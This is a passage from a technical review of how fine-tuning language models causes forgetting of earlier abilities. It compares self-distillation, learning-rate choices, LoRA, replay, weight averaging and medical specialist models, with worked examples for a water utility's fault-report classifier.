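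They also proved that repeated on-policy updates end at the successful model closest to the original, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The proof also concerns $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ was the better predictor of forgetting. The theorem therefore only partly explains the experimental results.

The equation above also implies that on-policy training helps less when only one output is correct. If $S$ contains only "burst main", both methods train the model towards the same answer. The utility would gain more from on-policy training if the model wrote an explanation before naming a category, because the model could then learn from explanations in its own style.

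Chen, Razin and colleagues also attributed low forgetting to on-policy data in *Retaining by Doing* (2026), based on experiments with Llama models.

### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many teams have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which turns such examples into on-policy training. One model plays two roles, and only the "teacher" receives the example answer:

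1. Give the student an input $x$ and let it write its own answer $\hat y$.
2. Give the teacher the same input together with an example answer $c$, and ask for a response of its own.
3. At each token of $\hat y$, calculate the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to every possible next token.
4. Change the student's weights $\theta$ to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
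5. Move the teacher's weights $\phi$ a small way towards the student's, and repeat.

The loss in step 4 is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x,c,\hat y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

and step 5 sets $\phi\leftarrow\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\phi$, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.05. A teacher that never changed gave weaker results, while one that copied the student at every step made training unstable.

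The method works only if the teacher can make good use of the example. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them as the teacher, with an example in its prompt. The teacher also stayed closer to the original model than a model after supervised fine-tuning did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

The next table gives accuracy on the new task and then the average over six older abilities, in percent.

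| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then training to imitate the original model on general prompts | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT was better on both measures in all three tasks. It was also tested on learning facts. After SDFT training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT and 91% for the original model with the right article in its prompt. On questions that used the facts indirectly, SDFT scored 98% and SFT 80%.

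SDFT required about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took four times as long. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text" even though it had been given no such text. The method also did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, which learned too little from the example in its prompt.

Later experiments were less favourable to SDFT. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested four models on tool use and three sciences, and all four models learned less on average with SDFT than with SFT. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose tool-use accuracy fell from 52.6% to 35.1% with SDFT but rose to 66.0% with SFT. SDFT did leave the model's average score on old abilities unchanged at 65.98.

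Zhu and colleagues proposed a version in which the teacher scores the tokens of the example answer instead of those in the student's own attempt. Every model learned more on average with this version than with SFT, and after training on tool use it kept 0.04 to 0.8 points more of its old abilities. This version is off-policy, so a teacher with access to the answer can help even without on-policy training.

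Self-distillation can also damage models that write long reasoning before they answer. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics with a related method, and all five got worse at competition problems, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Because the teacher received the full solution, it gave lower probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model corrects a mistake. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm. When the researchers turned off the long reasoning during training and turned it on again for the test, one model's average score barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%.

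Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used SDFT to raise a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on the same short answers lowered it to 23.5%. Competition mathematics probably depends more on finding and correcting mistakes than medical questions do, so a team should test a reasoning model on problems that need its full-length reasoning.

### Supervised training with gentler settings

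For each method, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reported the version with the best validation accuracy on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that selecting versions this way can make SFT appear to forget far more than it needs to. They repeated the tool-use experiment and compared two SFT runs with different learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples processed before each weight update).

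| Training | Tool use | Average of six old abilities | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| SFT, rate 0.00005, batch size 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| SFT, rate 0.00001, batch size 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| SDFT | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

The model trained with gentler settings scored 1.03 points lower on the new skill, tool use, but 9.27 points higher on the old ability, following instructions. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question, which is well within chance. A team that looked only at tool use would have chosen the other model, which had lost much of its ability to follow instructions.

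Joshi and colleagues found the same result in the setting used by Chen, Razin and colleagues. They started with the higher SFT learning rates from that team's published code, then tried lower rates with smaller batches. GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method that compares answers within a group. Each table cell gives the change on the new task, followed by the average change on five other tests, both in points.

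| Model and new task | SFT, aggressive | SFT, gentler | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage disappeared, although it still preserved slightly more prior ability in the small model. These results do not settle the question for *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared whole frontiers of new skill against retention. Their SFT settings already included a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 16, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat their experiments.

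They then compared SFT and SDFT under a rule that counts both gain and retention. Let $\lambda$ stand for the training settings, $\Delta_L$ for the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ for the average change over nine old abilities. The rule picks

$$\lambda^\star=\arg\max_\lambda\big[\Delta_L(\lambda)+\Delta_R(\lambda)\big]$$

For science and the bar exam, the researchers made this choice on validation questions and reported results on separate test questions, but the tool-use set was too small to split. All three experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The figures are in points.

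| New task | Method | Gain | Loss of old ability | Best gain if the loss may not exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 35.6 |
| Science | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 18.5 |

The methods performed about equally well on science and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on US bar-exam questions. SFT needed a learning rate of 0.00005 to learn much from these questions, and at that rate it also forgot more. SDFT is therefore worth the extra computation when SFT at a lower learning rate fails to teach the task.

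SDFT also needs carefully chosen settings. On the bar exam, choosing the SDFT version by new-task accuracy alone gained 0.1 points on the new task but lost another 3.1 points of old ability. Its advantage is that more settings work reasonably well and a bad choice usually does less harm.

The rule gives one new task as much weight as nine old abilities together, and another team might choose different weights. An average can also hide a serious loss. After the science training, instruction following fell from 73.3% to 64.2% in the selected SFT version and to 57.7% in the selected SDFT version. The utility relies on this ability for both its customer replies and its list of categories, so it should set a separate limit on how far this score can fall.

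Most of the forgetting showed up on tests where the model had to write freely, such as programming and following instructions. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed answer options. This fits evidence that fine-tuning often changes how a model responds before it erases what the model knows.

### When a lower learning rate made results worse

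In April 2026, Ren, Wang and colleagues reported the opposite effect of the learning rate. In their experiments with long mathematics solutions, the lower rate led to larger losses outside mathematics.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 64.2 |
| Rate 0.00005, one pass | 90.5 | 42.2 | 54.3 |
| Rate 0.00001, one pass | 82.2 | 34.4 | 40.5 |
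| Rate 0.00001, two passes | 88.9 | 38.2 | 41.6 |

The amount of training partly explains the difference. Joshi and colleagues lowered the batch size together with the learning rate, so their run at the lower rate took more steps. Ren, Wang and colleagues kept the batch size at 256 and lowered only the learning rate. The total amount of training can be roughly measured by multiplying the number of weight updates by the peak learning rate.

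| Run | Updates | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, aggressive | 126 | 0.00005 | 0.0063 |
| Tool use, gentler | 506 | 0.00001 | 0.0051 |
| Mathematics, higher rate, one pass | 80 | 0.00005 | 0.0040 |
| Mathematics, lower rate, one pass | 80 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 |

In the tool-use experiment, the run with the lower learning rate covered almost the same distance (learning rate multiplied by number of steps) as the higher-rate run. In the mathematics experiment, the lower-rate run stopped after a fifth of the higher-rate run's distance. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found in small models that this product is the right basis for comparing runs at low rates. Halving the rate about doubled the number of steps needed to reach a given loss.

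Stopping early was harmful because the model was learning a new way to answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues found that scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered. Early in training, the model wrote extremely long answers and kept following unproductive ideas. Its answers later became shorter and better, and after eight passes at the higher rate, instruction following reached 68.9%, above its starting level. The low-rate runs probably did not get past this early phase.

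The starting models also differed. Ren, Wang and colleagues used a pretrained model without instruction tuning, while Joshi and colleagues used chat models that already followed instructions and only had to learn new questions.

In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), lowering the SFT learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.000005 hardly changed results on a mathematics competition (22.1% and 21.3%). Instruction following fell from 73.9% before training to 54.4% with the higher rate, but only to 68.9% with the lower one. Mathematics itself therefore does not seem to be the cause of the drop. Both runs used the same batch size, so the amount of training can't explain all of it either.

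The utility's case is closer to the tool-use experiment, because the utility would be teaching a chat model to give short answers. It should start with a low learning rate and small batches, and check that training has raised sorting accuracy before concluding that the settings are safe.

### LoRA

LoRA changes a model only through small added matrices, so one might expect it to limit forgetting. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning by training Llama 2 models on programming and mathematics. With typical settings, the models learned these subjects better with full fine-tuning but kept more of their other abilities with LoRA.

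Marek and colleagues later found no such trade-off when they trained a language model with 205 million parameters on general text and then on 10 million tokens of mathematics. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. However, they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the result may not hold for well-tuned LoRA.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at a single setting can't establish whether LoRA offers a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. If LoRA gains 5 points less on the new task and loses 5 points less on old ones, full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might do the same. LoRA's more dependable advantage is that a team can remove the added matrices and get the original model back.

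### Replay and text that the model generates itself

Replay needs old training data, which a team that fine-tunes someone else's model usually lacks. Marek and colleagues showed that a language model can write a substitute. They added a second term to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the replay. $L_{\text{replay}}$ can be the next-token loss on the old or generated text, or the KL divergence between the original and current models on that text, which penalises any change in the predictions.

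In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and another kind of addition, one after the other. With ordinary training, learning each new task destroyed the earlier skills. When the model generated its own examples of the earlier tasks before each new stage and trained on them too, it kept all four skills.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To obtain replay text, they gave the model only the marker that opens a document and let it continue. It produced text like its pretraining data, including a research summary, a fairy-tale essay and computer code. With the KL penalty applied to this text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

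Replaying public text from another model's training data worked just as well with the KL penalty, but with the next-token loss it caused more forgetting than no replay at all. The next-token loss trains the model to imitate the unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only penalises changes in the model's predictions.

Replay also let Marek and colleagues use a high learning rate, which would otherwise have caused a lot of forgetting, and so reach the same result on the new task in fewer steps.

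Replay can't help a model that has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters can hold only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. After they pretrained such a model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A version with far less pretraining learned Spanish without its English declining. Small models with very long pretraining are therefore poor candidates for further training, which fits the earlier findings on catastrophic overtraining.

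Replay may even improve the new skill, as Kotha and Liang (2026) argue in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*. For the utility, self-generated text is the easiest form of replay to try because it needs neither old data nor labels. This text may not cover the model's behaviour in customer conversations, so the utility could also record the original model's replies to a few hundred past messages and apply the KL penalty to those replies.

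### Averaging the old and new weights

A team can also fine-tune a model normally and then mix its weights with the original ones:

$$\theta_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the original model, and setting $\alpha=1$ gives the fine-tuned one. The team can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training.

Mixing the two models' weights can preserve both skills because a classifier only has to give the correct category the highest score. Suppose the original model scores the correct category 3 points above the highest-scoring wrong one on a pump question, but 1 point below it on a fault report. The fine-tuned model is 1 point below on the pump question and 3 points above on the fault report. If the scores change in proportion to the weights, a half-and-half mixture puts the correct category 1 point ahead in both cases.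 Scores in a deep network do not change so regularly, so a team has to test the mixture.

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues developed this method, WiSE-FT, for image models such as CLIP in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2022). Compared with earlier methods, it raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on five sets of images that differed from ImageNet in style or source. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points, so mixing did not have to reduce accuracy on the new task.

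The evidence for language models is weaker. Abro and Tahir's method of removing weak weight changes gave better overall results than averaging, and merging has been unreliable with released models. The utility could still try a few mixtures, since each takes only the time needed to test it.

### The labels and tests that these methods need

Nearly all these methods assume that a team has labels or good example answers. Lower learning rates, LoRA, replay and weight averaging make supervised training less harmful, but the training still needs correct outputs. SDFT needs example answers, and reinforcement learning usually needs correct answers to check the model's outputs against.

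Some tasks provide their own feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher error messages from failed programs instead of example answers. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems after this training, compared with 41.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Sorting a fault report wrongly produces no error message, although a repair crew's notes might later show the mistake.

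Rewarding the majority answer needs no labels. Because it is on-policy, it might cause little forgetting, according to the KL account, but it can reinforce wrong answers.

A team also needs tests of the old abilities. Joshi and colleagues used 3,273 validation questions covering nine abilities, but found two ways to reduce the work. For the tool-use and bar-exam tasks, testing only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as testing all nine. They also tried a search that starts with the smallest batch size and a middle learning rate. If old abilities fall by more than 2 points, the search moves to a lower rate; otherwise it moves to a higher one. It took 4 training runs instead of 21 and found the best SFT settings for two of the three tasks.

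They could not identify the runs with severe forgetting from the training data alone, because neither the new-task loss nor the size of the weight changes distinguished them. They did not try KL divergence on the new task, which was the best predictor of forgetting in *RL's Razor*. The utility could calculate it on unsorted reports and discard the versions with the highest divergence before testing the rest.

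Detecting a small loss takes many test questions. Suppose the original and fine-tuned models differ in correctness on 10% of pump questions, and the fine-tuned model is 2 points worse overall. By the formula for testing two systems on the same items, the utility would need about 1,950 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the loss. It would need far fewer to detect a 10-point loss. Replies to customers have no single correct answer, so people would need to compare the two models' replies without knowing which model wrote which.

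## Observation of released models: what specialised versions gained and lost

Many companies and research groups have released specialised versions of general models, and anyone can test these against the originals. Released models are better evidence than laboratory sequences of what training does in ordinary projects, but weaker evidence of causes. Developers rarely release their failures, so a typical project may turn out worse than the published models suggest.

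### Medical models compared with their own base models

In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts, beat Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine, on medical exam questions. The result doesn't establish that specialised training is unnecessary, because the two systems came from different general models and the researchers had put a lot of work into GPT-4's prompts. Similarly, comparing GPT-4 with BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained from scratch in 2023 on financial and general text, can't show how much financial training would add to a given model.

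Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, removed most of these differences by comparing each of seven medical language models with the exact model its developers had started from. Most of the developers had continued pretraining on biomedical text, mainly research articles.

Jeong and colleagues also ran the same prompt search for both models in each pair. For each model, they tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of three solved examples, and kept the one that worked best on up to 500 validation questions. They then tested the models on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions and counted a difference as a win or loss only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

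A longer version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), covered ten medical models and added questions about clinical notes. The table gives the share of comparisons with each result.

| Questions | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, seven models | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
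| Clinical notes, ten models | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

If medical training had no effect, chance would produce a win in about 2.5% of comparisons and a loss in another 2.5%. Losses were far more common than that. Only one medical model, BioMistral-7B, consistently beat its base model on the knowledge questions, and both models did fairly badly.

The model may have done poorly on clinical notes because they contain more jargon and more grammatical errors than the research articles it was trained on. A water utility that trained a model on engineering journals could have the same problem with customers' fault reports.

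Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both models in each pair on labelled training questions. The medical models now did better on knowledge questions by an average of only 1.6%, and had no advantage on clinical notes. In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues had found an average gain of 3.5 points when they pretrained RoBERTa further on specialised text before fine-tuning it. Newer general models may gain less because their pretraining data probably already included much of the medical text.

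### How a comparison can flatter a specialised model

Earlier publications had usually described medical training as a success. Jeong and colleagues checked the evidence for nine medical models or model families. Three had not been compared with their base models, and none of the evaluations had tested whether the improvement was statistically significant.

Some evaluations compared models of very different sizes, such as Clinical-Camel-70B and GPT-4. In others, one model got more preparation than the other. Meditron-70B, for example, was fine-tuned on the training questions of one medical test and then compared with a model that had only a zero-shot prompt.

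Using the same prompt for every model can favour one of them by accident. When Jeong and colleagues used one fixed prompt and skipped the significance tests, medical training looked more useful than it did in their main comparison.

Test leakage can favour either the specialised or the general model. Med42's developers trained the models on several standard medical question sets, so Jeong and colleagues excluded the models from tests on those sets. A general model's pretraining data may also include the same questions, and outsiders usually can't check.

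### Newer medical models

More recent results are more favourable to specialised models. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models, including six recent medical ones, on 30 sets of medical questions and tasks. They gave each model a win rate from 0 to 1, which is higher the more often the model does better than others. The table covers questions whose answers a program can check.

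| Medical model | Win rate | General model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 4B 1.5 | 0.376 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Five of the six medical models beat their general counterparts, but two of these gains are doubtful. For AntAngelMed and Ling Flash, the paper's list of individual scores gives 0.489 and 0.487, which would make the gain negligible. Baichuan-M2, unlike Qwen2.5 32B, writes out its reasoning before it answers, so reasoning could explain its gain. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, scored slightly higher than Baichuan-M2 on these questions.

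The results were different again on open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions, where other language models graded the answers. Baichuan-M3 scored 0.568 and its base model scored 0.516. Baichuan-M3 was also noticeably cheaper to run because it wrote less reasoning before each answer.

Warner and colleagues used one prompt per test for all models, which may have helped some of the medical ones. Their grading program also accepted several answer formats, because small models and medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, even when their answers were right. A stricter program would have given the medical models lower scores. However, Jeong and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their test and forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, so format does not explain the earlier losses.

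General commercial models still did best. The five that Warner and colleagues tested took the top five places on the checkable questions, with win rates from 0.62 to 0.66. On open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 came first and second, ahead of Baichuan-M3. These models are probably much larger than most of the medical ones, so their lead does not show that medical training is useless. Still, a hospital able to use any model would have done better with a general one. MedGemma would have been worth trying if the hospital had to run a small model on its own computers.

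A specialised model can also fall behind quickly. When Jeong and colleagues wrote their paper, Llama 3 8B, a general model, ranked above Meditron-70B on a public leaderboard of medical question answering. Meditron had almost nine times as many parameters, but it was built on the older Llama 2.

### Counting the questions a model newly gets wrong

An average score can hide what a model has lost. Suppose the utility's model forgets which valve supplies Mill Lane but learns which one supplies Station Road. Its accuracy stays the same, but an engineer who needs to shut off Mill Lane now gets a wrong answer.

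*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compares models question by question. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer, $BT$, is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. The change in accuracy is $BT-F$.

Most of their tests were multiple-choice, so some of these changes come from luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or picks one of $k$ options at random. A share $1-\bar a$ of its answers are wrong, where $\bar a$ is its accuracy. Random guesses are wrong $k-1$ times for every time they are right, so the share of lucky guesses is

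$$x=\frac{1-\bar a}{k-1}$$

A lucky guess before training can become a wrong answer afterwards even if the model has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate how often this happens and subtract it:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}),\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70% after training, and 10% of the answers change from right to wrong. The share of lucky guesses before training is $0.20/3\approx0.067$. Multiplying this by the 30% of answers that are wrong after training gives 2%, so the corrected forgetting is $10\%-2\%=8\%$. The paper gives "about 6%" for this example, which does not follow from its formula.

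The same 2% applies to backward transfer, because swapping the two accuracies doesn't change the product. The correction therefore usually leaves the difference between gains and losses unchanged. The correction also gives an upper limit on forgetting, since a model can only forget answers it originally got right without guessing. In the example, these made up $80\%-6.7\%\approx73.3\%$ of the answers.

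The correction may be too small. It assumes that after training, the model has a 30% chance of wrongly answering a question that it guessed correctly before, the same as for any other question. If the model still does not know the answer and guesses again, that chance is 75%. Luck would then account for $6.7\%\times0.75=5\%$ of the questions, which is half of the apparent forgetting.

Real models do not pick at random each time, so the error is probably smaller in practice. One of the released models, INTELLECT-2, hardly changed during its last stage of training. After the correction, 1.3% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. Luck therefore had little effect in that comparison, although it could matter more for weaker models, which guess more often.

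### What nearly 30 released models lost and gained

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public tests. The table gives corrected shares of questions, in percent, for some of these combinations.

| Training | Model | Newly wrong | Newly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
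| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, little data | LIMO 32B | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, from a chat model, much varied data | OpenThinker2-32B | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning, much programming data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
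| Reasoning, much mathematics data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues describe most of the forgetting as low to moderate, and much lower than one would expect from studies that train a model on one task after another. The models with the largest losses had mostly trained on a single subject. Size also mattered. In s1.1, a family trained on a small set of reasoning examples, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion parameters to 3.9% with 32 billion. Luo and colleagues reported the opposite trend for laboratory sequences with smaller models.

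Losses were often concentrated in the culture and knowledge categories. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 18.8% of its answers to culture questions and 15.3% of its answers to knowledge questions went from right to wrong. In mathematics, 1.8% went from right to wrong and 22.1% went from wrong to right.

The losses in the culture and knowledge categories do not show that reasoning training generally erases what a model knows about history or society. The culture category has only two tests, on sports and film recommendations, and the knowledge category includes a test of counting objects and one of reading comprehension. In the same Qwen model, only 3.6% of questions in the liberal arts, which include history and law, were newly wrong.

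Many of the gains may also reflect better use of existing abilities. Pretrained models often need carefully written prompts to bring out these abilities, while instruction-tuned models respond to plain questions. Reasoning training does not always help. Warner and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Ministral, a family of small models, did worse than the chat versions on almost all their medical tests. They could not tell whether forgetting was the cause.

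Teams rarely have time to test a model on every subject, so it helps to predict where fine-tuning will change it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, predicted these changes without training the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. They put solved mathematics problems in the prompt and recorded which features changed most. Of the 100 features that changed most after fine-tuning on such problems, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most with the prompt.

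Scores should change more after training in subjects that strongly activate these features. For three models, the forecast had a correlation above 0.7 with the actual change in scores across subjects. The forecast predicts the size of a change but not whether the model will improve, so the utility could use it to choose which subjects to test, but not to decide whether to train.

### Averaging weights in released models

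Harmon and colleagues also tried to reverse forgetting by averaging the weights of the original and specialised models, as WiSE-FT does for image classifiers. Averaging failed in two of three cases with released language models.

Adding even a small share of the original weights made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B worse. Mixing OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model, with the chat model it came from made it repeat words or phrases, and it usually gave no final answer. The third model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly overall but still lost some correct answers.

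Harmon and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that long training may have moved the weights so far that mixtures of the two models no longer work. They also mixed only two models at a time, while earlier studies often mixed eight or more. The utility would probably get better results with a lightly fine-tuned model than they did with these heavily trained ones, but it should read some of the mixed model's answers before relying on a score.

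### Why another study found a loss of 33 points

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, published in October 2026, reported the much larger average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities. It compared 19 fine-tuned models with their starting models: eight trained on mathematics, eight on programming and three on estimating the nutrients in a meal. The table gives average percentage scores on some of the tests.

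| Test | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Mathematics | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Writing "answer" in the language of the question | Mathematics | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Following instructions | Programming | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | Programming | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Planning | Programming | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Replying in the user's language | Nutrition | 77.3 | 1.9 |
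| Recognising that a text is not about food | Nutrition | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The choice of models explains part of the difference from Harmon and colleagues' results. The researchers trained the three nutrition models themselves, with ten passes over 40,000 English meal descriptions in a single output format. Without the two tests of these models, the average loss falls from 33.2 to 23.7 points. The other 16 models had all been trained on mathematics or programming, while Harmon and colleagues also included instruction-tuned models, which developers train for general use.

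But at least four models appear in both studies: LIMO, OpenThinker2-32B, s1.1-32B and OpenThinker3-7B. In the question-by-question comparison, only 2.6%, 2.9%, 3.9% and 8.4% of their answers, respectively, were newly wrong. They are also among the eight mathematics models whose instruction-following scores fell by an average of 18.6 points. Much of the remaining difference must therefore come from the tests.

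Harmon and colleagues mainly measured whether a model could pick the right option. They told it exactly how to write its answer and gave pretrained models solved examples that showed the format. The later study mostly measured whether a model did what the user asked. Its multilingual mathematics test, for instance, checked whether the model wrote the word for "answer" in the language of the question, not whether the mathematics was correct.

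The method of counting can't explain the gap. Harmon and colleagues counted only losses, without subtracting gains, which should make forgetting look larger.

A model can show forgetting on one measure and little on another. For example, the mathematics training of Ren, Deng and colleagues made Qwen3-4B break a format instruction far more often but barely changed its accuracy. Harmon and colleagues likewise found that forgetting looked much larger when they gave coding models chat-style prompts without solved examples, because the models mixed their answers with code.

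Models trained on programming did badly in both studies, so their problems may go beyond format. One with 14 billion parameters lost 73.4 points on questions about a conversation. In most other cases, users would notice much less change in the facts than in the model's ability to reply in a particular form. The utility needs both, so it should test its customer replies for language and format as well as for correct facts.

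Across 11 models trained with reinforcement learning, the average score for following instructions fell only from 42.8% to 42.6%. This fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training causes less forgetting. However, all 11 came from models that had already been trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Those earlier models scored only 37% or 59% on this test, so their scores had less room to fall than those of the mathematics models.

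### Giving the specialist's answer to the original model

The same study proposes a way to use a specialised model without accepting its losses. The method, SFT-as-context, has two steps:

1. The fine-tuned model answers the question.
2. The original model receives the question and this answer, with an instruction to keep the answer unless it contains a definite error or breaks a requirement of the task.

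Only the original model's reply goes to the user. The method needs no training beyond the fine-tuning already done. It also works through ordinary text, so the second model can be a commercial one whose weights are private.

To measure success, the researchers calculate how much of the gap between the two models the method recovers. If $s_0$ is the original model's score, $s_1$ the fine-tuned model's and $s$ the score of the combination, then

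$$R=\frac{s-\min(s_0,s_1)}{|s_0-s_1|}$$

On competition mathematics, the original models averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned ones 56.0% and the combination 53.8%, so $R$ is about 95%. On programming problems the scores were, in the same order, 20.1%, 55.5% and 53.4%. Scores for general abilities stayed within an average of 2.2 points of the original models' scores.

The combination can also do better than either model alone. On mathematics problems with a format requirement, the original 7-billion-parameter model gave correct answers in the required format in 17.4% of its responses, and OpenThinker3-7B did so in 13.6%. Using the correct answers to pick the better of the two responses each time would have raised the rate to 23.3%. The combination reached 30.0%, because the original model could correct the format of an answer that it could not have worked out itself.

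A second look at the question is not enough to explain these gains. The original nutrition models hardly changed their estimates when they received their own answers instead of the specialists'. When the fine-tuned models reviewed their own answers, they still replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time.

The paper's theoretical explanation resembles the account of Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, in which a model first infers what kind of task a prompt contains. Write the original model's probability for a reply $y$ to an input $x$ as a weighted average over possible tasks $\theta$:

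$$P_0(y\mid x)=\sum_\theta w(\theta\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,\theta)$$

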